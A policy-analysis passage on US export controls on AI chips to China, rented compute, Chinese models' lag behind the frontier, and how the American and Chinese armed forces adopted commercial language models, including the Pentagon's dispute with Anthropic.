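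The controls covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of the link between chips, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by slowing the link. Its A800 and H800 compute as fast as the A100 and the newer H100, respectively, but exchange data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes a second. Training spreads a model over many chips that swap results, so it takes longer with a slower link, though engineers can reduce the loss by sending less data. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s.

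BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. BIS had learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as the controlled ones, so it dropped the link condition and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data center chip now needed a license if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. For somewhat weaker chips, the seller only had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an objection.

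The density test stops a manufacturer from dividing a powerful chip design into smaller chips and selling more of them. An eighth of an H100 would have a TPP of only 1,978, well under 4,800, but its density would still be about 19.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the notification band began, and its density of 2.9 was also low enough to avoid the controls. It does arithmetic at 15 percent of the H100's speed, but its memory is about a fifth faster, because BIS had set no limit on memory. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token, so memory speed usually determines how fast the model writes. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for serving users.

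| Chip | TPP | Link between chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | License needed since October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 | License needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until November 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licenses since January 2026 |
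| B200 | 40,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | BIS normally refuses |

The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies' purchases abroad. BIS had found reports of Chinese firms buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, so it required a license for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS repeated this requirement in guidance on May 31, 2026, because changes to other rules had left exporters unsure whether it still applied.

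### Memory chips and model weights

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, made nearly all of it. The rule covers stacks that move more than two gigabytes a second per square millimeter, and every type then in production exceeded that limit. The rule targeted Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which still had to import the memory. BIS also widened its controls on chipmaking machines.

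BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued by the outgoing Biden administration in January 2025, would have required a license to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions for trusted buyers. It was also the only one of these rules to cover models themselves. It would have required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, but it did not cover open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took five times that much compute.

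Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026. American law therefore never restricted the export of model weights in practice.

### Changes of course on the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July the government said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. By then, Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and were discouraging companies from buying it.

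President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the limit BIS set in 2022. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. BIS now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, is under both limits.

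Under BIS's conditions, shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers and may not delay American orders. A laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each batch, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year.

Under these conditions, a Chinese company could apply for H200s in Shanghai with some hope of success, but BIS would normally refuse to let its subsidiary in Malaysia have the same chips. The subsidiary could still rent them there without a license.

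### Chips rented abroad

Renting chips was legal because BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of data in their suitcases to train models on about 300 rented servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

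The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect that it also diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that the Chinese executive helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed.

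Days later the government closed much of the rental route. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, three days after it was announced. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world if the supplier knows that the data center will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The rule exempts computing for the recommendation systems of shops and social media.

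"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s or 300 of the newer B200s. V3's final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so a customer renting just under the limit would need 2.8 million / 758 ≈ 3,700 hours, or about five months, to repeat it. Training Grok 4 on the same number of H100s, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would take more than fifty years. The limit therefore still leaves enough computing power for small models and for serving a modest number of users, but not for training a frontier model. BIS adds up the chips in linked data centers, so customers cannot avoid the limit by splitting a contract among them.

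The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies building data centers there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid a quarrel with China.

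### How many chips reached Chinese developers

Nvidia's legal sales in China and Hong Kong came to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, 13 percent of its revenue. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast in 2024 that Nvidia would sell China more than a million H20s that year. A million H20s have about the same total processing performance (TPP) as 150,000 H100s, but they are equivalent to many more H100s for serving users.

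Stockpiles softened the effect of each new rule. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 A100s before the 2022 controls, and SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and H20s. Tencent's president said in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. When companies asked for more time to adjust to the 2022 rule, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

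Smuggling is hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. This suggests that smuggling mattered, but the range is too wide to determine how much.

Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of AI chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025. The two figures for 2025 are closer than one might expect, since the American government has reason to play down Huawei's output and Huawei has reason to announce ambitious plans.

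Huawei's 910C does arithmetic at about 80 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, and Huawei makes up for the weaker chips by linking more of them. Its 384-chip CloudMatrix system does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, but SemiAnalysis estimated that it draws nearly four times as much electricity. China has plenty of power, so this is tolerable. Huawei's bigger problem is that its early output depended on foreign parts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through intermediaries, enough for about a million 910Cs, which use two dies each. Once such stocks run out, Chinese factories have to make both the dies and the memory without the best chipmaking machines.

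| Source | Period | Chips | Roughly equal to this many H100s, by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H20 sales (SemiAnalysis's forecast) | 2024 | Over 1 million | 150,000 |
| Smuggling (central estimate) | 2024 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| Huawei (Kessler's upper limit) | 2025 | 200,000 | 160,000 |
| Megaspeed's reported deals | Several years | 300,000, at $40,000 each | 300,000 or more |

The last row assumes a typical price for a chip and its share of the server, and Megaspeed's chips may have served customers from several countries. Even so, this one rental company may have bought about as much computing power as China got in 2024 from smuggling and Nvidia's legal sales combined. Rules on what crosses the Chinese border missed a large part of the supply, and BIS did not change them until late 2026.

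### The lag before and after each rule

| Period | Best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy freely | Lag of Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | About 19 months for models as good as GPT-3 |
| October 2022 to November 2023 | H800 | Long, up to 14 months |
| November 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | Fell to about four months with R1 |
| April to December 2025 | None for data centers | More than eight months by December |
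| 2026 | None, but licenses possible for the H200 | Four to eight months |

The lag shrank after the 2022 and 2023 rules, but this does not show that the controls failed or even helped Chinese developers, because other things changed at the same time. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 persuaded Chinese companies to spend far more on language models, and from late 2024 reasoning models gave followers a cheap way to catch up. The figures for 2020 to 2022 also come from a different method. The table would look much the same if the controls had added three months to every lag.

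The lag grew during 2025, after the US government stopped H20 sales. This timing fits the argument for controls only loosely. Developers don't train leading models on H20s if they have better chips, and most Chinese developers had them. Losing the H20 should mainly have reduced their capacity to serve users, which benchmarks do not measure.

### Evidence that controls slowed Chinese developers

Chinese developers have said that limited computing power holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2 in late 2025, the company said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that it planned to use more. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said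 in January 2026 that American companies could devote enormous computing power to next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

A Chinese developer's statement that it lacks chips is good evidence of a shortage, because the company is telling customers and investors that its models may fall behind. However, a developer with a weaker model would rather blame American policy than its own researchers, and Chinese companies were lobbying for access to Nvidia's chips.

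Lin's complaint also indicates that a chip shortage harms research most. A company short of chips cuts research first, because experiments can wait but customers leave if the service is slow. The shortage should therefore lead mainly to fewer new ideas rather than smaller final models. That would fit the record of Chinese developers, who follow closely but rarely lead.

Problems with chips seem to have delayed at least one model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips, could not complete the run, and went back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's to serve users. The failure reflects Huawei's software and the links between its chips as much as the American rules. But DeepSeek would have had much less reason to try Huawei's chips if it could have bought as many of Nvidia's as it wanted.

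Chinese companies paid smugglers, rented servers through Singapore and flew data to Malaysia in suitcases. This behavior is stronger evidence that the chip shortage hurt them than their statements about it.

### Evidence that controls spurred efficiency and Chinese chips

The contrary argument is that a shortage of chips forced Chinese companies to improve. The usual example is V3, which DeepSeek designed around the slow links between H800 chips. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of the H20, partly to give domestic chipmakers customers. Huawei planned to double its output, which suggests that it expected more customers.

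The argument that chip scarcity helps laboratories by making them more efficient is weaker than it looks, because American laboratories can use DeepSeek's published methods on far more chips. If scarcity were good for research on balance, American laboratories could get the same benefit by using fewer of their own chips, and none has done so.

The argument that the controls pushed China to make its own chips is more serious, because a Chinese chip industry would outlast any American rule. But China wanted one well before 2022. BIS wrote in 2024 that Chinese leaders had sought an independent chip industry for decades, and Peng Cheng Laboratory trained PanGu-α on Huawei processors in 2021, when it could still have bought A100s. The controls gave Huawei a guaranteed market, because Chinese companies that could previously have bought better chips often had no other choice. They also made it harder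 for Huawei to obtain the machines and memory it needs. So far the harm to Huawei's supply seems to have outweighed the benefit of the guaranteed market, since its planned output for 2026 is equivalent to fewer than half a million H100s, while American companies are buying much faster chips by the million.

### Whether the effects come years late

Supporters of controls often respond to evidence of a short lag by saying that the effects take time. DeepSeek's V3 also supports their argument, since it was trained on H800s and released thirteen months after BIS ended license-free sales of that chip in November 2023. R1 followed in January 2025 and mostly showed what Chinese companies could do with chips from before the stricter rule, though it made the controls look useless.

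A fixed stock of chips quickly falls behind when the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year. A company that matched the leaders in November 2023 and bought no more chips would have had a fifth of their computing power after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. Chinese companies kept buying chips by the routes described above, so the real gap was smaller.

Supporters of the controls can say every year that the effect is still to come, which weakens the argument. By July 2026, nearly four years after the first rule, Moonshot could train Kimi K3, a model with four times as many parameters as V3, and the lag was still four to six months. Supporters reply that the controls were leaky, since Chinese companies had the H800 for the first year, the H20 for the next year and a half, and rented chips throughout. That is fair, but it means the controls as written had not had the promised effect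 on models by then.

The November 2026 rule should give a better test, because Chinese developers will have less rented computing from February 2027. The models they train on what remains should appear from late 2027. If rented computing was important, their lag should then grow. A lag well beyond eight months by 2028 would support the argument about delay, and an unchanged lag would count heavily against it. However, BIS also began to allow H200 sales in 2026, and large legal sales would hide the effect of losing the rented chips.

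### What the lag would have been without controls

Estimating the controls' effect means comparing the actual lag with what it would have been without them. That requires knowing how many more chips Chinese companies would have bought, which depends on their budgets as well as the law. It also requires a way to convert computing power into months of lag, and a guess at how much weaker Huawei and how much less efficient DeepSeek would have been. American laboratories would also have had fewer chips, because factories cannot make enough of the best ones for everyone. This is why BIS attached its conditions about American supply to H200 sales.

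The best published estimate of this kind, which covers chips rather than models, comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes selling Hopper chips to China. It calculated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The ranges are wide because they depend on how many chips China would buy and how one measures a chip's performance. Neither scenario has happened, since smuggling continued and BIS restricts H200 sales.

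A rough conversion into months is possible with the arithmetic that gave an expected lag of 17 months for a tenfold shortage. If controls cut Chinese computing power by a factor k, and the leaders' effective computing power grows by a factor g each year, the controls add

log k / log g years

to the lag. As before, g is 5 if only compute grows and 15 if both sides also share better methods.

| Controls cut Chinese computing power by a factor of | Added lag if g = 15 | Added lag if g = 5 |
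|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 17 months |

Budgets suggest roughly which row applies. In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion in a single year. The difference in spending alone would therefore leave Alibaba short by a factor of about 4.5. If the actual shortage is tenfold, export controls account for the remaining factor of 2.2, which adds three and a half to six months.

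This estimate is probably too high, because the same arithmetic predicts a total lag of ten to 17 months and the actual lag is four to eight. Chinese developers evidently make up for missing chips better than the formula implies. Scaling the estimate down in proportion gives an added lag of about one to three months. The budgets could make that figure too low, because Alibaba might have spent much more if it could have bought the best chips. A reasonable guess is that the controls added a few months to the lag by 2026, and that Chinese models would still have trailed slightly without them.

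Controls also make chips more expensive or harder to get for states that only want to run a downloaded model.

### Lag, money and organizational change

Chinese models trailed the frontier by four to eight months in 2026, and export controls probably account for one to six months of that gap. The rule on rented chips is too new to have affected any model.

Chinese companies paid Nvidia $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025, and Megaspeed's reported deals were worth another $12 billion. Few other states could spend as much, and most of them need American permission to buy the chips.

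The controls required governments to reorganize more than copying models did. China had to build up a chip industry and persuade its own companies to buy from it. The United States had to police sales in dozens of countries, and its departments disagreed about how strictly to do so.

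## How the American armed forces took up commercial models

The United States is home to most of the frontier developers, has the world's largest defense budget and faces no export controls on its own chips. Its armed forces therefore show how long adoption takes when a state has both money and models. Any delay between a model's release and its military use comes from the Pentagon or from the conditions companies attach to their products.

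### From ChatGPT to GenAI.mil

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and the Pentagon spent most of the next two years studying the technology. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, set up Task Force Lima to evaluate generative AI. A month later the US Space Force temporarily barred its staff from using generative AI tools on government computers because it worried about data security. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell replaced the task force in December 2024. The new office inherited 15 possible uses, from command and control to software development, and planned trials of four, according to an announcement on the website of the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force unit.

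Some parts of the armed forces moved sooner. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on the military's unclassified network. Anthropic says it began working for the armed forces that same month and was the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks. It had released its Claude 3 models in March, so the military may have started with a model about three months old.

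Large direct contracts came a year later, in June 2025, when the Pentagon gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million for prototypes, DefenseScoop reports. On July 14 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced its full set of frontier AI contracts. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received a contract with a ceiling of $200 million, according to GovConWire's *CDAO Partners With Frontier AI Companies to Strengthen National Security Capabilities*.

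In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. The site offered only Google's Gemini until August 31, 2026, when it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

| Date | Step | Months since ChatGPT's release | Scale |
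|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Task Force Lima begins | 8 | A study group |
| June 2024 | NIPRGPT opens; Anthropic starts supporting the military | 18 | An experiment and early use |
| March 2025 | The Pentagon starts using Claude Gov, a version for national security work | 27 | Through Anthropic's partners |
| July 2025 | Contracts with four frontier companies | 31 | Up to $200 million each |
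| December 2025 | GenAI.mil opens with Gemini | 36 | 80,000 users at launch |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil | 45 | Open to about 3 million people |
| September 2026 | GenAI.mil's busiest reported week | 45 | More than 2 million users |

GenAI.mil grew quickly after its launch. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) gives the June figure of 1.5 million as daily users, though other reports just say users. The total was almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, more than 2 million people, about two-thirds of everyone with access, used the platform in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

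### What office staff do with it

These counts show that people open the website, but not how much work they do with it. Most of the known uses are paperwork. ChatGPT's military version is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can use it to fill out travel forms. Pentagon officials have boasted of writing reports to Congress with GenAI.mil (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

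*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) gives two officials' contrasting accounts of using AI. One uses it for everything possible and refuses to see any staff work that has not been through it at least once. The other pays for Claude at home and claims to do in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil was not connected to this official's inbox, did not let other software call the models, and did not let users build agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

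The twelvefold difference is one person's guess about their own work, so it is weak evidence of how much the armed forces are losing. The complaint about agents may not apply everywhere, because Pentagon trainers were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them in July. But a chatbot without access to a user's files and messages can only help with what the user pastes into it, which limits the benefit however good the model is.

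A rule that staff must use AI also inflates the number of users. Some of the two million users in September may have logged in because a superior told them to.

### Intelligence and targeting

Claude was used for intelligence work well before most office staff had a chatbot. US intelligence and defense agencies have used it since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's favor. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

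The best-known military use of a commercial model is in the Maven Smart System, the software company Palantir's successor to Project Maven, a drone-footage program. The American military used the system, which included Claude, extensively in its 2026 attacks on Iran, according to Tangermann's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon Still Relying Heavily on It*. Scientific American reports that Claude summarizes information for the Pentagon but cannot fire a weapon. Claude's summaries can still influence which targets an officer considers, so the line between intelligence work and targeting is less clear than this description suggests.

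The American armed forces added a language model to a system for war before they gave one to office staff, even though drafting reports is the easier use. This was probably because Palantir's software was already on the classified networks and had users whose job was already to read large amounts of information. Adding a model to it changed one component, whereas GenAI.mil had to serve three million people with very different jobs.

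### What caused the delays

Security checks took the most time. Anthropic's clearance for top secret work took 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon also grades cloud services by Impact Level, and a service needs Level 5 to handle the most sensitive unclassified data. Claude received Level 5 approval in June 2025, about a year after Anthropic says it began working with the military.

The checks can take months even after the Pentagon has decided to adopt a product, as they did with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9, 2026, that ChatGPT would be added to the platform. In June the company expected a debut in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that it arrived on August 31, after months of security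 testing. That was 203 days after the announcement, and at its recent pace the frontier advances about eight points on Epoch AI's scale in that time.

Some of this delay recurs with each new model, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before anyone uses it in operations. Anthropic cannot update a deployed model the way companies update ordinary software, so it has to train a new one. If each approval takes six months, the armed forces will always use a model that is at least six months old.

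Procurement law caused less delay than one might expect. OpenAI's deal was an "other transaction" agreement, which avoids most of the usual purchasing rules. The military also got Claude through contractors such as Palantir before it had a large contract with Anthropic. This was quick, but it meant a subcontractor's terms of use applied inside a military system.

In a separate training effort, the CDAO created a task force that helps units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, build GenAI.mil into their routines (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*). Data remains a problem because unclassified and classified networks are separate, each with its own suppliers and approvals.

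### The dispute over permitted uses

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that Claude could join GenAI.mil only if the company dropped all its restrictions and allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose but would not accept a supplier's limits, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).

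The Pentagon objected on practical grounds that the boundaries of the two categories were unclear. An official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026) that negotiating individual uses would be unworkable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, also said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it for permission in exceptional cases. Anthropic replied that its limits were only a promise in a contract, and that it could not see the military's prompts or change or switch off a model once the military had it.

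Anthropic is right that it could not disable Claude in the middle of a battle. But a supplier can decline to provide its next model, which gives it real influence because models become outdated within months. The Pentagon therefore had a reason to want more than one supplier, but it would need a much stronger reason to call Anthropic a security threat.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he shared Anthropic's two limits.

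Replacing Claude was slow. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, get security approval for the replacement and learn how the new model tends to fail. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps had already ruled out using Claude in Maven by March 20.

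By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude, Fortune (2026) reports. On September 10, nine days after the Pentagon's own 180-day deadline, Michael put the share for classified work at about 90 percent and expected to finish that month. He said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, but he had written the memorandum that justified excluding Anthropic and so had reason to call the change a success. He also admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. GenAI.mil also relied on a single model, Gemini, for almost nine months.

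The government kept working with Anthropic in other ways. The company announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and within weeks news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was deploying it. The reported deployment came less than two months after the ban, and the lag between announcement and deployment is the shortest in the American record.

The two court rulings differ because the Pentagon used two laws to exclude Anthropic. The August ruling against the government remains in effect for one law. On September 25, the appeals court upheld the exclusion under the other by two votes to one, finding that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge wrote that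 the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon continues to exclude Claude.

### Organizational capital in a state with money and models

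The American armed forces had the money and the models, and still took three years to give most of their staff an approved chatbot. Horowitz's theory would explain this by organizational capital, but part of the delay was a choice, just as a state may reasonably choose not to build a weapon that it could. Waiting was reasonable in 2023, because models made many factual errors and staff could have done real harm by pasting secret plans into a public website.

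Caution explains the later delays less well. By February 2026 the Pentagon had decided that it wanted ChatGPT and had the money and a willing supplier, but it still took almost seven months to get it. That delay reflects how the organization works. The replacement of Claude in Maven, which was finished months before September, suggests that the Pentagon can move faster when a secretary gives an order and a deadline.

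The growth of GenAI.mil fits Horowitz's prediction that tools suited to existing jobs spread fast. It gives less evidence about the slower process Ding and Dafoe describe, in which a force reorganizes its work around a technology. Two-thirds of the staff used the website in one week, but at least one official still could not connect it to email.

### Lag, money and organizational change

About 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the American military began using a commercial frontier model, and at 36 months it gave most of its staff access to one. In 2026, the lag for individual models ranged from a few weeks for Mythos Preview to nearly seven months for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil.

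The four contracts of 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million, or about $270 for each person with access to GenAI.mil. The contracts mainly pay for prototypes, so the $270 is not the website's cost per person.

Using the models for office work required security approvals, training teams and pressure from superiors, but little change to anyone's job. Connecting the models to the military's own data and letting them act on it will require more, and the Pentagon had only begun to do this by late 2026.

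## How the Chinese armed forces took up DeepSeek and other models

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the collective name for China's armed forces, publishes no figures comparable to the Pentagon's announcements of how many people use GenAI.mil. Outsiders have to infer how the PLA uses language models from its researchers' papers and patents, its suppliers' marketing and, above all, its tenders, the public notices in which military units invite companies to bid for contracts. These sources show fairly well when PLA units became interested in a model, but rarely when they began using it.

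### Before DeepSeek

*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security firm Recorded Future, found that the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, was discussing ChatGPT's value to commanders by March 2023, less than four months after the chatbot's release. An article that April suggested that ChatGPT could help analysts search the internet in peacetime and combine battlefield reports in wartime.

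By November 2023 DataExa, a private firm in Xiamen, was advertising Tianji, which it calls China's first military large model. It developed Tianji on a platform that included Zhipu and Tsinghua University's ChatGLM, Meta's Llama, and BLOOM, which was trained partly with French public money. Tianji comes in sizes from 7 billion to more than 130 billion parameters, according to China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, and the 130-billion version appears to need six Huawei Ascend chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 260 of the chips' combined 384 gigabytes, so a headquarters could run the model on a single server.

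DataExa says that a PLA theater command uses Tianji to plan ammunition transport. It also says that a joint command center cut the whole sequence, from threat assessment through attack damage assessment, to eight seconds. No weapon could reach a distant target and return damage data in that time, so the figure can only describe the software's processing time. DataExa has a commercial interest in both claims, and nobody outside the company has confirmed either.

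Military researchers were meanwhile adapting American models. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes ChatBIT, which researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences built from Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama to answer military questions and analyze public information. They did so although Meta's license forbade military use. Meta had introduced the model in February 2023, and the researchers published their paper sixteen months later, in June 2024.

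Adapting a model takes little computing power. Researchers often use low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. If one layer is a 5,000 by 5,000 table of weights W, the adapted layer is W + A × B, where A is 5,000 by 8 and B is 8 by 5,000. Training then sets 80,000 numbers instead of 25 million, about 0.3 percent as many.

ChatBIT scored higher than Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama, on two standard measures of translation and summary quality. Both count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, so a model trained on military text can score well without being a better analyst. Engineers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar and reported scores 25 to 31 percent higher, but only in simulation.

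Other researchers used American models they could not download. In a 2025 paper, members of PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, said they had used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize military source code, AsiaOne reports. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries because they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material and wanted one that ran entirely on military networks.

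### The two months after R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and Haver dates the earliest PLA or defense industry tender that mentions DeepSeek to February. By late May there were more than 150 mentions, though this count includes repeated mentions of the same document. Haver found far fewer references to ChatGLM or Alibaba's Qwen.

In March a military unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber range, a closed network on which staff practice attack and defense. McFaul and Bresnick (2026), in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, report that the unit required the range to work with DeepSeek and other large models and to offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Both work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and their article previews a larger study of the PLA's language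 model purchases.

The PLA unit made its request two months after R1, which trailed OpenAI's o1-preview by about four months. The unit was therefore asking for this level of capability about six months after an American company first offered it.

Later tenders covered more kinds of work and more models. The entries for October 2024 and 2026 come from IANS's account of the congressional investigation, *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), and the other entries come from McFaul and Bresnick.

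| Date | What the unit wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, which staff could adapt locally | Zhipu's GLM |
| March 2025 | A cyber range | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Chips for research on radar and infrared signatures | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, analysis of flight paths and comparison of images | DeepSeek |
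| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen |
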